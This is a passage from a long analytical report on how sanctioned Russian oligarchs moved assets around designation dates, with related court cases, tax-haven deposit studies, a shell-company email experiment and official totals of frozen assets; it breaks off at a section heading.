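Much of the disagreement disappears if the target's balances and other people's contracts have different deadlines. The United States froze VTB's balances on the first day and gave its counterparties a month to finish their business. Sberbank initially kept both its balances and its access. Washington wanted to cut this very large bank off from the dollar without freezing its assets, and an immediate block would have trapped the money of many more customers. The delay would be much harder to justify if the aim had been to freeze money.

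Even the VTB approach leaves some room for leakage. The target's own counterparties and their banks usually decide whether each payment belongs to an old contract, and they have little time to check before the deadline.

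## Russian oligarchs, 2022: assets moved before designation

On 31 January 2022, just over three weeks before the invasion, the British and US governments threatened to freeze the assets of rich Russians close to the Kremlin if Russia attacked Ukraine. Unlike Sberbank, which later learned the exact minute of its cutoff, these people did not know whether or when anyone would designate them. The EU designated the first of them 28 days after the threat. By then or within days, several had transferred assets worth billions of dollars to relatives and business partners.

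The table covers six men and measures each man's warning time from 31 January to his first designation by the EU, the UK or the US. Dates are in 2022 unless stated otherwise.

| Person | Transfer | Asset and value | EU | UK | US | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Abramovich | Early February | Ten trusts, at least $4 billion | 15 March | 10 March | None by January 2023 | 38 days |
| Petr Aven | 28 February | $5 million in cash | 28 February | 15 March | 11 August 2023 | 28 days |
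| Alexey Mordashov | 28 February | Mining stake of about $1.1 billion and part of a $1.7 billion travel stake | 28 February | 15 March | 2 June | 28 days |
| Mikhail Fridman | 2 March | At least three UK companies, value unknown | 28 February | 15 March | 11 August 2023 | 28 days |
| German Khan and Alexei Kuzmichyov | March | Stakes in a bank's parent company, over $4 billion | 15 March | 15 March | 11 August 2023 | 43 days |

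Only Abramovich's transfer clearly came before any of the three had designated him. Aven's and Mordashov's took place on the day the EU listed them, and Fridman's came two days after his EU listing but 13 days before his British one.

### Abramovich's ten trusts

Roman Abramovich, then the owner of Chelsea Football Club, kept much of his wealth in offshore trusts run by MeritServus, a firm in Cyprus. In early February 2022, ten trusts with assets of at least $4 billion were rewritten in favour of his seven children, the youngest aged nine. The children ended up with between 51 and 100 percent of the beneficial ownership of each trust. The assets included luxury properties, superyachts, helicopters and private jets. The Guardian found this in MeritServus files leaked by an anonymous source, and the Moscow Times summarised its findings in *Abramovich's Trusts Reorganized Before Russia Sanctions*.

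Work on the changes began days after governments threatened sanctions, according to a Guardian article that Nsemgh reposted. Britain designated Abramovich about a month later. Neither he nor MeritServus would answer the newspaper's questions about the changes.

OCCRP's *Abramovich's Kids, Lithuanian Citizens, Shield His Wealth from Sanctions* (2023) reported that two of Abramovich's adult children held Lithuanian passports. But EU citizenship does not prevent a listing. The EU listed Aven even though he had been a Latvian citizen since 2016.

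Weeks before the invasion, Abramovich's ex-wife, Dasha Zhukova, also became the majority beneficiary of a trust controlling his collection of more than 350 artworks, according to ICIJ's *Leak reveals majority interest in Roman Abramovich’s nearly $1 billion art collection*. The valuation of nearly $1 billion dates from 2018. The art trust may be one of the ten already counted in the $4 billion, so adding the two sums could count it twice.

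The $4 billion should not be counted as leakage, because a villa stays where it is when a trust changes its beneficiaries, and a government can still freeze it by showing that the former beneficiary kept control. But the changes in February meant that freezing it took more work. A bank that looked up the owners on 10 March would have found seven people, none of them on a sanctions list, and someone then had to prove that their father still controlled the assets.

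### Five million dollars for Aven's estate

Petr Aven helped build Alfa Group, which owns Russia's largest private bank, and had a mansion in Surrey, south of London. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, traced a payment for the mansion through British court papers. On 28 February 2022 Abacus, a Cypriot firm that administered Aven's trusts, had an Austrian bank send $5 million from an account it managed. The account belonged to a fund called Dendar, and Aven was the sole beneficiary of the trusts behind it. A few days later the money reached a British HSBC account held by a company that Aven's estate manager, Stephen Gater, controlled.

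The EU listed Aven that same day, but officials disagree about when the sanctions took effect. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) said they began at 5:49 p.m., after Abacus had initiated the payment. An EU official told the journalists that they applied from 12:01 a.m. The Austrian central bank agreed with the NCA, reasoning that sanctions start when the EU publishes them, while an official at the Austrian interior ministry agreed with the EU official. If the sanctions began at 5:49 p.m., the $5 million left before designation. If they began at 12:01 a.m., it left after designation but before blocking, and the payment may have been illegal.

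HSBC had no duty to freeze the money when it arrived, because Britain had not yet listed Aven. Britain listed him on 15 March, and HSBC froze three linked accounts on 23 and 25 March, eight and ten days later. In May the NCA obtained court orders over nine accounts holding almost £1.5 million. The NCA failed to tell the judge that OFSI had already licensed Aven to draw on some of the accounts for household expenses. The licences allowed him more than £600,000 a year, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Petr Aven* (2024).

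The case never reached trial. In July 2024 Gater agreed to give up £783,827.34, according to Police Professional's *NCA recovers £780,000 in the first UK forfeiture of sanctioned funds*. Aven's lawyers had denied any wrongdoing. Gater had told HSBC that the large payment was only "streamlining", with the estate's upkeep now paid every six months instead of monthly. Abacus replied that it could not have known about the designation in advance, that two banks had let the payment through, and that it then froze everything connected with Aven.

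Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, concluded that Aven exploited the two-week gap between the European and British lists. That may be right, but the settlement did not establish it, and some of the facts fit Gater's account. Someone trying to protect a fortune would be unlikely to send it to Britain, which was threatening to freeze such money. The sum was only about 0.1 percent of the $4.2 billion that Forbes estimated Aven was worth. The payment makes more sense as money to run a large house than as an attempt to move his wealth out of reach, although paying household costs would still have been unlawful if he did it after the freeze.

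### Mordashov and the Alfa shareholders

The trade magazine Financial Advisor reported that on 28 February the steel magnate Alexey Mordashov transferred control of a roughly $1.1 billion stake in Nordgold, a London-based mining company, to Marina Mordashova, whom it called his wife. He also moved part of his $1.7 billion stake in the German travel company TUI from a holding company in Cyprus to one in the British Virgin Islands. Corporate filings can take days to become public, so a bank that checked the registers that week could still have seen the old owner's name.

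Italian police seized Mordashov's 215-foot yacht on 4 March. The transfers in the filings were worth far more than most yachts, but pictures of frozen yachts dominated the news.

On 2 March, Mikhail Fridman, Aven's business partner, transferred control of at least three British companies to a former employee of LetterOne, the investment firm Fridman had co-founded. The EU had already listed him, but its freeze did not bind companies or banks in Britain.

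German Khan and Alexei Kuzmichyov, two other Alfa shareholders, transferred their stakes in ABH Holdings, a Luxembourg company that owned Alfa-Bank affiliates, to Andrei Kosogov in March, according to the sanctions research company Kharon. Kosogov, a long-standing colleague, was not on any sanctions list. His holding rose from 3.9 to about 41 percent, and media reports valued the transfers at more than $4 billion. Fridman kept about 32 percent and Aven about 12.4 percent.

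Without the transfer, blocked owners would have held roughly 80 percent of the company once all four men were under sanctions. After it they held about 44 percent, so the 50 percent rule no longer blocked the company. The transfer therefore affected the other owners' share of the company's assets as well as the 37 percent that had moved. In March 2023 Fridman and Aven agreed to sell Kosogov their remaining Alfa stakes, but ICIJ reported that the sale was still waiting for Cypriot regulators that September.

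### Why the lists did not match

Each government must build a case under its own law, and its freeze binds only people and companies within its jurisdiction. In the EU, all member governments have to agree on each name. Britain had no quick way to copy its allies' designations until 15 March 2022, when a new law let ministers adopt them by an urgent procedure. Ministers used it that day, which is why the date appears so often in the table. The United States did not list the four Alfa shareholders until August 2023, more than 17 months after the EU had listed Aven and Fridman.

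If Britain had listed Aven on 28 February, HSBC would have had to block the $5 million when it arrived, provided the bank recognised whose money it was. If Britain had also listed Fridman that day, he could not lawfully have handed over his British companies on 2 March. Coordinated lists would not have affected Abramovich's trusts, which were reorganised before any government acted.

Freezing assets quickly also carries a legal risk. In April 2024 an EU court annulled the February 2022 listings of Aven and Fridman because the Council had not shown enough evidence of their links to President Putin. Their assets stayed frozen only because the Council had listed both men again in March 2023. A government that acts within four days may lose in court two years later, but waiting for better evidence gives the target more time to move assets.

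### What banks reported, and what the owners say

These cases came to light through leaks, court papers and company filings, but US banks saw many more. In December 2022 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, published an analysis of 454 reports that financial institutions filed between March and October that year about Russian oligarchs, senior officials and other sanctioned people. It described similar patterns around the time of the invasion. People transferred money and ownership of assets, some oligarchs passed trusts to their children, and some people bought property or other expensive goods.

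Suspicious activity reports record a bank's suspicion and do not prove anything about the customer. Banks filed ten such reports about Aven around 23 March 2022, which led to freezing orders over nine accounts. The NCA later released three of the accounts, saying it had no grounds to suspect that they were connected with unlawful activity. It eventually recovered about half of what it had frozen.

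Adding up the sums in such reports would not measure leakage either. The sending and receiving banks can both report the same transfer, and a report on an account may include lawful payments. The total would also miss transfers that no bank found suspicious.

Many of the owners say their transfers were lawful or had nothing to do with sanctions. Marina Mordashova said the shares she received were part of succession planning. Andrey Melnichenko, the founder of the fertiliser producer EuroChem, had put his companies into a Bermuda trust in 2006. A director of the trust's companies testified that Melnichenko had convinced him that he gave up his assets at that time. Transfers before designation are usually legal, and very rich families also rearrange their property for tax, divorce and inheritance reasons.

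The timing is still hard to dismiss, particularly for the ten trusts changed within days of a sanctions threat. A better test would compare how many transfers took place in February 2022 and in an ordinary month, just as the study of Russian banks compared targeted banks with others. The known cases cannot be used for that comparison because journalists and investigators looked specifically for transfers close to the sanctions.

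Even an honest motive would not change the leakage figure, which counts a genuine gift made after the threat became credible.

### Does a transfer to a relative or partner defeat a freeze?

The EU first responded by listing the relatives. On 3 June 2022 it listed Mordashova, 95 days after the Nordgold transfer, and Melnichenko's wife, Aleksandra, 86 days after it had listed him.

Melnichenko withdrew as the trust's beneficiary sometime between 8 and 10 March, and the EU listed him on 9 March. Under the trust's terms, his wife automatically replaced him. Financial Advisor put his stake in EuroChem and SUEK, a coal company, at roughly $17 billion. On 7 May, 27 days before his wife was herself listed, the trust's directors transferred shares worth several billion dollars or euros to her personally, according to the English High Court's judgment in *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 and another v Societe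 Generale S.A. and others* (2025).

That dispute was about guarantees worth more than €280 million that the banks Société Générale and ING had refused to pay to a Russian EuroChem company. EuroChem argued that the Melnichenkos no longer owned or controlled it. The judge, Mr Justice Bright, heard one of the trust's directors call Melnichenko "the decision-maker" and then deny having meant it, and he found the denial "utterly unconvincing". He also read a plan to preserve value for "the historic owner", which senior managers had circulated five days after the listing. He had no doubt that they meant Melnichenko. According to Serle Court's *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 and anr v Société Générale S.A. and ors*, the court found that Melnichenko still owned and controlled the company and that the banks did not have to pay. The transfer to his wife therefore did not free this money, but the court did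 not decide this until July 2025.

Mordashova challenged her listing in the EU General Court, arguing that she was no longer married to Mordashov. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Court Upholds Close Family Member Sanctions Listing Criteria* (2024) reported that the judges pointed to their shared surname and four children, and treated his transfer of more than $1.6 billion to her as evidence of trust between them. According to the official summary of *Mordashova v Council* (2024), a wish to arrange the succession was irrelevant to whether the two had common financial interests.

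In June 2023 the EU also added a rule that made it easier to list immediate family members and other people who benefit from a leading Russian businessperson, because such businesspeople were distributing assets among family members and others to hide their wealth or keep control of it.

A family tie alone does not justify a listing. Courthouse News reported that the General Court struck down the listing of the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, because it rested solely on their relationship. The wife of the steel businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy won because she had separated from him and could live independently on the sale of her shares, according to Agence Europe's *Appeals by three members of Pumpyanskiy family upheld by General Court*. The wife of the billionaire Gennady Timchenko lost her final appeal in August 2025. The Court of Justice required common interests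 beyond the family relationship and accepted that she and her husband had them, according to the legal journal eucrim.

A sale at a fair price is harder to challenge than a gift. Oleg Deripaska, an aluminium magnate, sold an Austrian ski hotel to a company owned by his cousin, Pavel Ezubov, between December 2021 and January 2022. The Council of the EU treated the sale as one of several benefits that justified keeping Ezubov on its sanctions list. In *Ezubov v Council* (2025), the EU General Court annulled two renewals of his listing because the Council had not shown that he was the one who gained from the sale. He remained listed under a later renewal that the case did not cover. The ruling makes economic sense because, if Ezubov paid what the hotel was worth, Deripaska was no poorer, and the asset to look for was the money he received.

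Trusts raised a different problem, because the trustee is the legal owner and the deed may deny a sanctioned person any access to the assets. In one case that the Court of Justice decided in May 2026, the timing was similar to that of the Abramovich reorganisation. On 7 February 2022, a deed excluded the man who had set up a Bermuda trust from any future benefit. The EU listed him three weeks later, and on 16 March Italy froze four companies that the trust held.

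The court ruled that a freeze covers trust assets if the listed person can still use them, benefit from them, dispose of them or influence the trustee's decisions about them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, any one of these powers is enough, even if it exists only in practice. *Sanctions and trusts* (2026), from Brick Court Chambers, explains that a clause in the deed promising to comply with sanctions does not protect the assets. National courts can treat a needlessly complex structure, or a company set up or altered shortly before sanctions, as a warning sign. But the judges did not presume that a transfer to a spouse just before a listing is evasion, and they left the Italian courts to decide who really controlled these assets.

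In the EU, transferring assets to a wife or child often only delays a freeze if the giver keeps any real control over them. The delay was about three months in the two cases above where the EU listed the wife. The transfer also means officials must prove that the giver still has control, despite paperwork showing otherwise. A genuine gift to a financially independent relative can prevent the assets from being frozen.

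Transfers to business partners are more likely to escape a freeze than transfers to spouses, especially under American law. The US test starts from ownership, so Kosogov's 41 percent would count towards the threshold only if officials showed that the sale was a sham or designated him too. The EU could look at whether the sellers kept control, but colleagues leave less evidence of this than a married couple who share homes and money.

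Selling an asset after it has been frozen is much harder. Deripaska's Russian holding company held 28.5 million frozen shares in Strabag, an Austrian construction company. Dimitry Beloglazov, a Russian businessman, took part in a scheme to buy the holding company so that the shares would no longer count as Deripaska's. The EU listed Beloglazov for this, and the General Court upheld the listing in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU General Court rejects Beloglazov’s Russia de-listing case* (2026).

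### Deripaska and Rusal, 2018

Deripaska had been through a more sudden freeze four years earlier. On 6 April 2018 OFAC designated seven Russian oligarchs and 12 companies connected with them (Thompson Hine, 2019). They included Deripaska, his holding company En+ and Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. He had been given a hint 67 days earlier, in late January, when the US Treasury published a list of 96 Russian billionaires that included him. But the Treasury said it was not a sanctions list and announced no date for sanctions.

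All six men in the table at the start of this section were also on that list. If the list counts as the first credible threat, they had about four years of warning before 2022 rather than four to six weeks, and far more of their transfers fall within the warning period. The shorter period is better for most purposes, since the men had gone four years without being sanctioned and few people would rearrange a fortune because of a list that copied a magazine's ranking. But the shorter period leaves out anything the more cautious among them moved in 2018.

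Rusal's shares in Hong Kong lost about half their value on Monday 9 April, the first day of trading after the company's designation was announced. According to a US Treasury document on the case, the price of aluminium soared over the following weeks, and subsidiaries in Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica, Guinea and the United States faced imminent closure. A shareholder who wanted to sell before the freeze would have had to do so the previous week, without knowing it was coming.

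Those closures would have hurt workers and customers who had nothing to do with Deripaska, and OFAC eased the sanctions after 17 days. On 23 April 2018 it issued a licence that let US persons maintain or wind down existing business with Rusal until 23 October, partly because the company had petitioned to be taken off the list, as Baker McKenzie reported. OFAC removed Rusal, En+ and a third company from the list on 27 January 2019, 296 days after designating them, but kept Deripaska on it.

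Delisting required Deripaska to cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to below 45 percent and the companies to replace much of their boards. The ownership change resembled the one at ABH Holdings in March 2022, where listed owners also went from a large majority to about 45 percent. But OFAC negotiated the terms for Rusal, and the companies agreed to continuing audits and reports, according to Hughes Hubbard's *OFAC to delist Deripaska companies*. The Alfa shareholders arranged their own transfer, so outsiders had to work out afterwards whether the sellers had really given up control.

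The Rusal case also complicates any capture rate for Deripaska. OFAC blocked his shares on the first day, but ten months later the companies were no longer under sanctions, and he had lost control of them without the US government taking any of their assets. The Treasury said it had designated the companies because of their entanglement with Deripaska, and that its aim was to reduce his ownership and end his control.

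## Tax havens and shell companies: where sanctioned money goes

Leaks and court papers revealed how a few oligarchs moved assets in early 2022. To find out how common this is, economists have studied bank deposits in tax havens, which combine low taxes with financial secrecy. Two teams found that these deposits often rise when a country comes under sanctions, but neither could tell whose money it was.

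### What bank deposits reveal

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, collects quarterly figures on what banks in one country owe to residents of another. Thirty countries publish these figures in enough detail to show, for example, how much Russian residents held in Swiss banks in June 2014. If deposits from a sanctioned country jump after sanctions and deposits from other countries don't, the sanctions may be the cause.

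The figures record only the immediate owner of an account, which is often a shell company. Such a company has no real business and usually little more than an address. If a Russian owns a company in Panama that has an account in Zurich, the Swiss bank reports a debt to Panama. Kavakli, Marcolongo and Zambiasi explain in *Sanction-busting through tax havens* (2023) that a stand-in can appear as the company's legal owner, and that some havens refuse to share ownership records. Shell companies also have lawful uses, such as limiting an investor's liability, but they make a freeze harder to carry out because a bank may not know that a listed person owns its customer.

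Shell companies can mislead researchers. If a Russian moves money from a personal account in Zurich to an account held by their Panamanian shell company at the same bank, Russian deposits appear to fall although the money is still in Zurich.

The BIS figures also leave out property, art, yachts, and shares and other portfolio securities, which make up about three quarters of offshore wealth, so they would have missed most of what was in Abramovich's trusts. Russian residents typically held about $15 billion in the three havens that one of the teams studied for Russia. Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Offshore Finance Limits U.S. Sanctions Against Russia* cites an estimate of more than $1.3 trillion for all Russian assets offshore, roughly 90 times as much. Owners can also respond to sanctions without moving deposits. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain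 Russia's Oligarchs* describes research co-authored by Jinhwan Kim that found oligarchs softened the effect of sanctions by reshuffling the ownership of their companies.

Frozen deposits stay in the figures because the bank still owes the money. A rise in deposits is therefore a sign that money arrived, but some of it may since have been frozen.

### Sanctions on individuals and on whole economies

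Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler (2025), in *Bypassing Sanctions*, studied US and EU financial sanctions from 1996 to 2015. They looked at deposits in Switzerland, Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Hong Kong, Macao and Chile, and left out havens inside the EU, which must enforce EU sanctions.

They used the same kind of comparison as the study of German banks, a method called difference-in-differences. If a sanctioned country's deposits rise by 25 percent while those of other countries rise by 5 percent, the method attributes the difference to the sanctions. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers checked this by looking at the quarters before sanctions, when the groups had mostly moved together. In simplified form, their model is:

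log(Deposits) = β × Sanction + country-pair effect + quarter effect + controls

Sanction again equals 1 while the depositors' country is under sanctions. The two fixed effects account for lasting ties between countries and for shocks that hit every country at once. The controls include national income, tax rates and civil conflict.

When the United States sanctioned individuals in a country, that country's deposits in tax havens rose by about 18 percent, and its deposits in Switzerland rose by 23 percent. Most of the increase came in the quarters right after the sanctions took effect, but quarterly data are too coarse to show the timing more precisely.

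Broad US sanctions, which restrict a whole economy or freeze the state's assets, had the opposite effect and cut haven deposits by about 30 percent. Langenmayr and colleagues suggest that people brought money home to support struggling firms, or that banks in the havens closed their accounts. Some depositors may also have moved their money into the name of a shell company, which the data would also show as a fall in deposits.

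The 18 percent rise after US sanctions on individuals is the firmer of the two results. The researchers repeated the analysis with several other statistical methods, and all showed a significant rise. For broad sanctions, one alternative method showed a fall of only about 1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even the firmer result does not show that people moved the money to gain secrecy. Deposits in ordinary financial centres such as Britain and Germany also rose after US sanctions on individuals, by an estimated 10 percent. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no change or a rise as large as the one in the havens.

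The separate effect of EU sanctions is harder to establish because almost all EU sanctions on individuals in the data coincided with American ones. When the EU and the US sanctioned individuals at the same time, the estimated effect on deposits in tax havens was negative but not statistically significant.

### Russia after 2014

The researchers also studied Russia on its own, using a method called synthetic control. No single country resembles Russia closely enough to show what would have happened without the 2014 sanctions, so they compared Russia with a weighted average of countries that were not under financial sanctions. They chose the weights so that the average's haven deposits tracked Russia's before the sanctions. Ethiopia received the largest weight, 23 percent, followed by Georgia with 10 percent. Ethiopia's economy is very different from Russia's, but the method mainly requires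 that deposits moved in the same way.

From 2014 to 2016, Russian deposits in Switzerland, Jersey and the Isle of Man were on average 15 percent higher than those of the artificial Russia, a gap of about $2.25 billion. In Switzerland alone the gap was 29 percent. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the researchers ran the same test on each comparison country as if it had been sanctioned in 2014. Few of them showed a gap as large as Russia's. Russia's gap shrank after 2016.

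Oil prices and the ruble also collapsed in 2014. Langenmayr and colleagues argue that this left Russians with less money to send abroad, so the true effect of the sanctions was probably larger than 15 percent. But a falling currency gives savers a reason to move money into francs or dollars, so the ruble's fall could explain part of the rise.

Russia also fits poorly with the wider results. The United States and the EU sanctioned Russians together in 2014, and in the wider study joint sanctions on individuals did not raise haven deposits. Russia may be an exception because its elite already kept unusually large sums offshore.

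Money in a haven can still be frozen if the haven later joins the sanctions. Switzerland did not restrict Russian accounts during the years studied, but it joined the sanctions in 2022. Swiss banks could then freeze money that had been there since 2014, if its owner was listed and the bank knew who the owner was.

### When owners set up their offshore companies

The Panama Papers, files leaked from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, show when some sanctioned people set up their companies. Researchers started with more than 30,000 names on the US sanctions list and 3,500 on the EU's, and found 31 people with both a known sanctions date and a known company founding date. Most had set up the company years before they were sanctioned. The researchers found the same pattern among 22 relatives and associates of sanctioned politicians and officials in a wider set of leaks.

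Langenmayr and colleagues think that many of these people originally wanted the companies for other purposes, such as evading tax, and moved more money into them after sanctions began. That would fit the rise in deposits, but the founding dates don't show how much money the companies held or when it arrived. Almost no companies appear to have been founded after a listing, but this is also weak evidence that havens turned listed people away, since listed people have good reason to keep their names off the papers.

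If this pattern is general, much of the wealth that escapes a freeze was hidden long before any threat of sanctions. Faster designation would not catch it unless officials already knew who owned the shell companies.

### Are havens different from other places?

A war or political crisis can prompt both sanctions and capital flight, so a rise in haven deposits may have little to do with the sanctions. *Sanction Havens* (Kavakli, Marcolongo and Zambiasi, 2025) therefore compares a country's deposits in havens with its deposits elsewhere in the same year, because a crisis that makes people send money abroad in general should affect both.

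They measure the severity of sanctions by the share of world GDP that belongs to the countries imposing them, from 0 for no sanctions to 1 if the whole world takes part. In simplified form:

Deposits = exp(β × Haven × Severity + other effects)

Haven equals 1 if the deposits are in a tax haven. The other effects control for anything that changes in the depositors' country or the host country in a given year, and for lasting ties between the two. The estimate of β was 0.549, so if the whole world sanctioned a country, its haven deposits would grow about 70 percent more than its other deposits. At the median severity in the data, 0.54, the difference would be about 34 percent.

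The 70 percent is a relative change, so haven deposits need not rise. For a country with $100 million in havens and $100 million elsewhere, the gap would be 70 percent if the haven deposits grew to $170 million or if the other deposits shrank to $59 million. Both probably happen. In the team's 2023 version, which made a different comparison, sanctions by the whole world would cut deposits in the sanctioning countries by 38 percent and raise those in havens by 31 percent.

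Using leaked files, the team also estimated that residents of a country under the most severe sanctions set up 70 percent more offshore companies. In the Panama Papers, by contrast, listed people had mostly founded their companies years earlier. The findings may differ because the estimate covers everyone in a sanctioned country, including people who are not yet listed but may set up companies because they expect to be next.

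### Does it matter who imposes the sanctions?

Kavakli and colleagues found that havens attracted just as much of this money when they had formally joined the sanctions as when they had not, and concluded that havens do not enforce them. The evidence does not establish this, because sanctions often apply only to listed people. A Jersey bank can freeze every listed customer's account and still lawfully take deposits from worried people who are not listed.

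Whether a haven belonged to the Financial Action Task Force or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made no measurable difference either, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. When the team grouped all havens together, residents of sanctioned countries seemed to prefer those outside the OECD. The study of German banks had found that task force membership mattered, but it measured the banks' lending in sanctioned countries, while this one measured where residents of those countries kept their deposits.

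Only American leadership seemed to stop more severe sanctions from pushing more money into havens. The United States had to initiate or organise the sanctions, because its participation in a coalition had no effect by itself. This pattern appeared only after 2001, when the Patriot Act gave the US government stronger financial powers. The team thinks this is because havens fear being cut off from the dollar, and Washington uses this threat only for sanctions it cares about.

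The table shows only how much more haven deposits grow than other deposits, as implied by the team's estimates for the whole period.

| Share of world GDP imposing sanctions | Led by another country | Led by the US |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 30 percent more | 24 percent more |
| 50 percent | 68 percent more | 14 percent more |

The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so the first row roughly describes sanctions that the United States imposes alone. American leadership makes little difference for these sanctions, but it matters much more when a large coalition follows.

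This helps reconcile the two studies, which seem to disagree about US sanctions. Langenmayr and colleagues found that US sanctions on individuals raised haven deposits, and in the table, the US acting alone would also raise them. Kavakli and colleagues did not separate sanctions on individuals from those on whole economies. If the most severe US-led sanctions were mostly on whole economies, the two studies agree that such sanctions did not drive money into havens.

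The two studies both find that sanctions can push money into havens, but they use the same BIS deposit data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Both also count deposits from all of a country's residents, most of whom are not on any sanctions list. Neither study therefore gives a capture rate, and an 18 percent rise in haven deposits does not mean that 18 percent of the targets' wealth escaped.

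### Asking for a shell company in a sanctioned name

Law firms, accountants and specialist company agents usually set up shell companies. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) tested whether such firms would set one up for a sanctioned person. They emailed 6,068 firms around the world asking for a shell company or a corporate bank account. They did not email banks, because deceiving a bank is a crime in the countries concerned.

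Some emails carried the names of six Russian officials sanctioned under Magnitsky laws, which are named after a Russian anti-corruption investigator who died in prison in 2009. The researchers changed only the middle initial. For each name, every result on the first page of a Google search was about the case or the sanctions, so even a quick check would have revealed the connection. The other emails came from ordinary-sounding customers in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The researchers compared the replies to see whether firms treated the sanctioned names differently.

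They ran the test from November 2019 to December 2020 and again in May 2022, three months after the invasion of Ukraine. The paper reports more than 10,000 emails, while *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion*, a press release from UT Austin, the university of two of the researchers, reports about 5,000. The percentages below come from the paper. An "offer without ID" means that the recipient replied and was open to the business but asked for neither photo identification of the real owner nor a meeting in person.

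| Countries and period | No reply: sanctioned name | No reply: ordinary name | Offer without ID: sanctioned name | Offer without ID: ordinary name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a Magnitsky law, 2019–20 | 77.5% | 75.6% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| With a Magnitsky law, May 2022 | 84.5% | 68.1% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| Without one, 2019–20 | 64.0% | 62.8% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Without one, May 2022 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

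Before the invasion, firms treated sanctioned Russians much like anyone else, even where the law forbade dealing with them. After the invasion, far fewer firms answered emails sent in sanctioned names. The Magnitsky laws had not changed, and in May 2022 the gap in unanswered emails was almost as wide in countries without such a law (14 percentage points) as in countries with one (16 points). The researchers found a somewhat stronger effect in countries with the law, but concluded that the war had changed firms' behaviour more than the law had, perhaps because firms feared for their reputations.

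According to UT Austin, a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous shell company in 2020 and twice as many by mid-2022. The paper's figures also give about 14 for the first period, counting requests for bank accounts as well, but about 25 for the second. Part of that increase arose because the researchers sent a larger share of the later emails to countries with a Magnitsky law, where offers were rarer in both periods. In those countries the number rose only from about 24 to 30, and the 24 is based on just ten replies. In the other countries it rose from about 10 to 19.

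Sending ten more emails takes almost no effort, so access remained easy for anyone willing to keep trying. It may be even easier than the experiment suggests, because a real target would probably not apply in his own name. But a firm that did not mention identification in its first reply might have asked for it later. The researchers did not put any sanctioned person's money into an account, so the test measures how well firms screen customers but not how much money gets through.

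### Would it work better to target wealth managers?

Closing off firms one by one is hopeless if thousands of them can set up a shell company. Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023) argue in *Complex systems of secrecy* that governments should instead target the much smaller group of wealth managers who design and run rich people's offshore arrangements. They say these trusted advisers, who understand the law of several countries, are harder to replace than the agents who file company paperwork.

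The researchers used leaked offshore records to map which clients used which managers. The Russian part of the map has 6,311 clients but only 510 managers and other intermediaries. They then deleted the three managers with the most clients, one at a time, and measured how much of the network stayed connected. The Russian and Chinese networks broke into disconnected pieces after one or two deletions, while the networks of clients in the United States and Hong Kong barely changed.

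The leaked records also include 26 Russian oligarchs who were sanctioned after the 2022 invasion. Markom Management, a small London firm with 369 clients in the records, had links to six sanctioned oligarchs, while the Bermuda office of the large law firm Appleby had 72,316 clients and links to two. ICIJ reported that at least 16 offshore entities belonging to the metals magnate Alisher Usmanov were tied to a single firm on the Isle of Man. Chang and colleagues believe that oligarchs with dangerous secrets share them with as few advisers as possible.

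The deletion test is weaker evidence about real sanctions than its dramatic result suggests. Clients in the records had an average of 1.04 managers each, so deleting a manager necessarily cuts off nearly all of that manager's clients. A real client could hire someone else, and his company would still own its assets in the meantime. The map also depends on which firms' files leaked. An oligarch who appears to have one adviser may have others whose files are still secret. The links don't include amounts, so it is unclear whether the best-connected managers handle the most money.

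Targeting managers is still reasonable on practical grounds. A manager often knows who really owns a company when its bank does not. A manager can also prevent a last-minute transfer, such as the rewriting of Abramovich's trusts, by refusing to act for a client who expects sanctions.

Governments have partly adopted the idea. In June 2022 the United States banned some accounting and company-formation services for Russian clients, and the EU and Britain introduced similar bans. Chang and colleagues expected these bans to test their argument. A fair test would have to track whether the clients lost control of their assets or only changed advisers.

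## What share of targeted wealth is frozen

Sanctions froze about 47 percent of the Russian central bank's holdings, an estimate based on roughly known values for both the amount frozen and the amount held beforehand. For private Russian wealth, the published figures are consistent with almost any share between 10 and 90 percent, mainly because nobody knows how much the people on the sanctions lists owned outside Russia.

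### The official totals

EU governments have frozen more than €28 billion of private assets, according to the European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations*, last updated in April 2026. The Commission does not say how much of this is cash, company shares or houses. A Commission spokesperson gave a lower figure, €24.1 billion, in Report's *Volume of frozen private Russian assets in EU exceeds €24B*.

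Britain publishes two totals for frozen assets. For its annual review, OFSI asks everyone who holds frozen assets to report their value. The 2024 total for Russia was £22.5 billion, excluding anything with only an approximate value, such as the contents of a safe deposit box. OFSI also keeps a running total of what assets were worth when they were frozen, which had reached £28.7 billion by May 2025. A Treasury minister was still using that figure in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freezing of Assets* (2026). The running total includes homes, bullion and shares. It probably exceeds the assets' current value because prices change and licences let owners withdraw money (OFSI, 2023).

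Switzerland had frozen CHF 7.4 billion by 31 March 2025, according to Odessa Journal's *Value of Russian assets in Switzerland rises to 7.4 billion francs*. This figure excludes 14 properties, as well as cars, planes and works of art.

The value of Russian assets frozen in Switzerland fell from CHF 7.5 billion in November 2022, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss note another slight rise in frozen Russian funds*, to CHF 5.8 billion in the figures published in April 2024. The drop was mostly due to causes other than leakage. The Swiss government released CHF 140 million after finding no legal basis for the freeze, and changes to the sanctions list removed a net CHF 100 million. Lower market prices probably explain most of the rest. The total then recovered, partly because officials found more assets, as Swissinfo's *More Russian assets frozen in Switzerland* reported.

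### Who froze the $58 billion?

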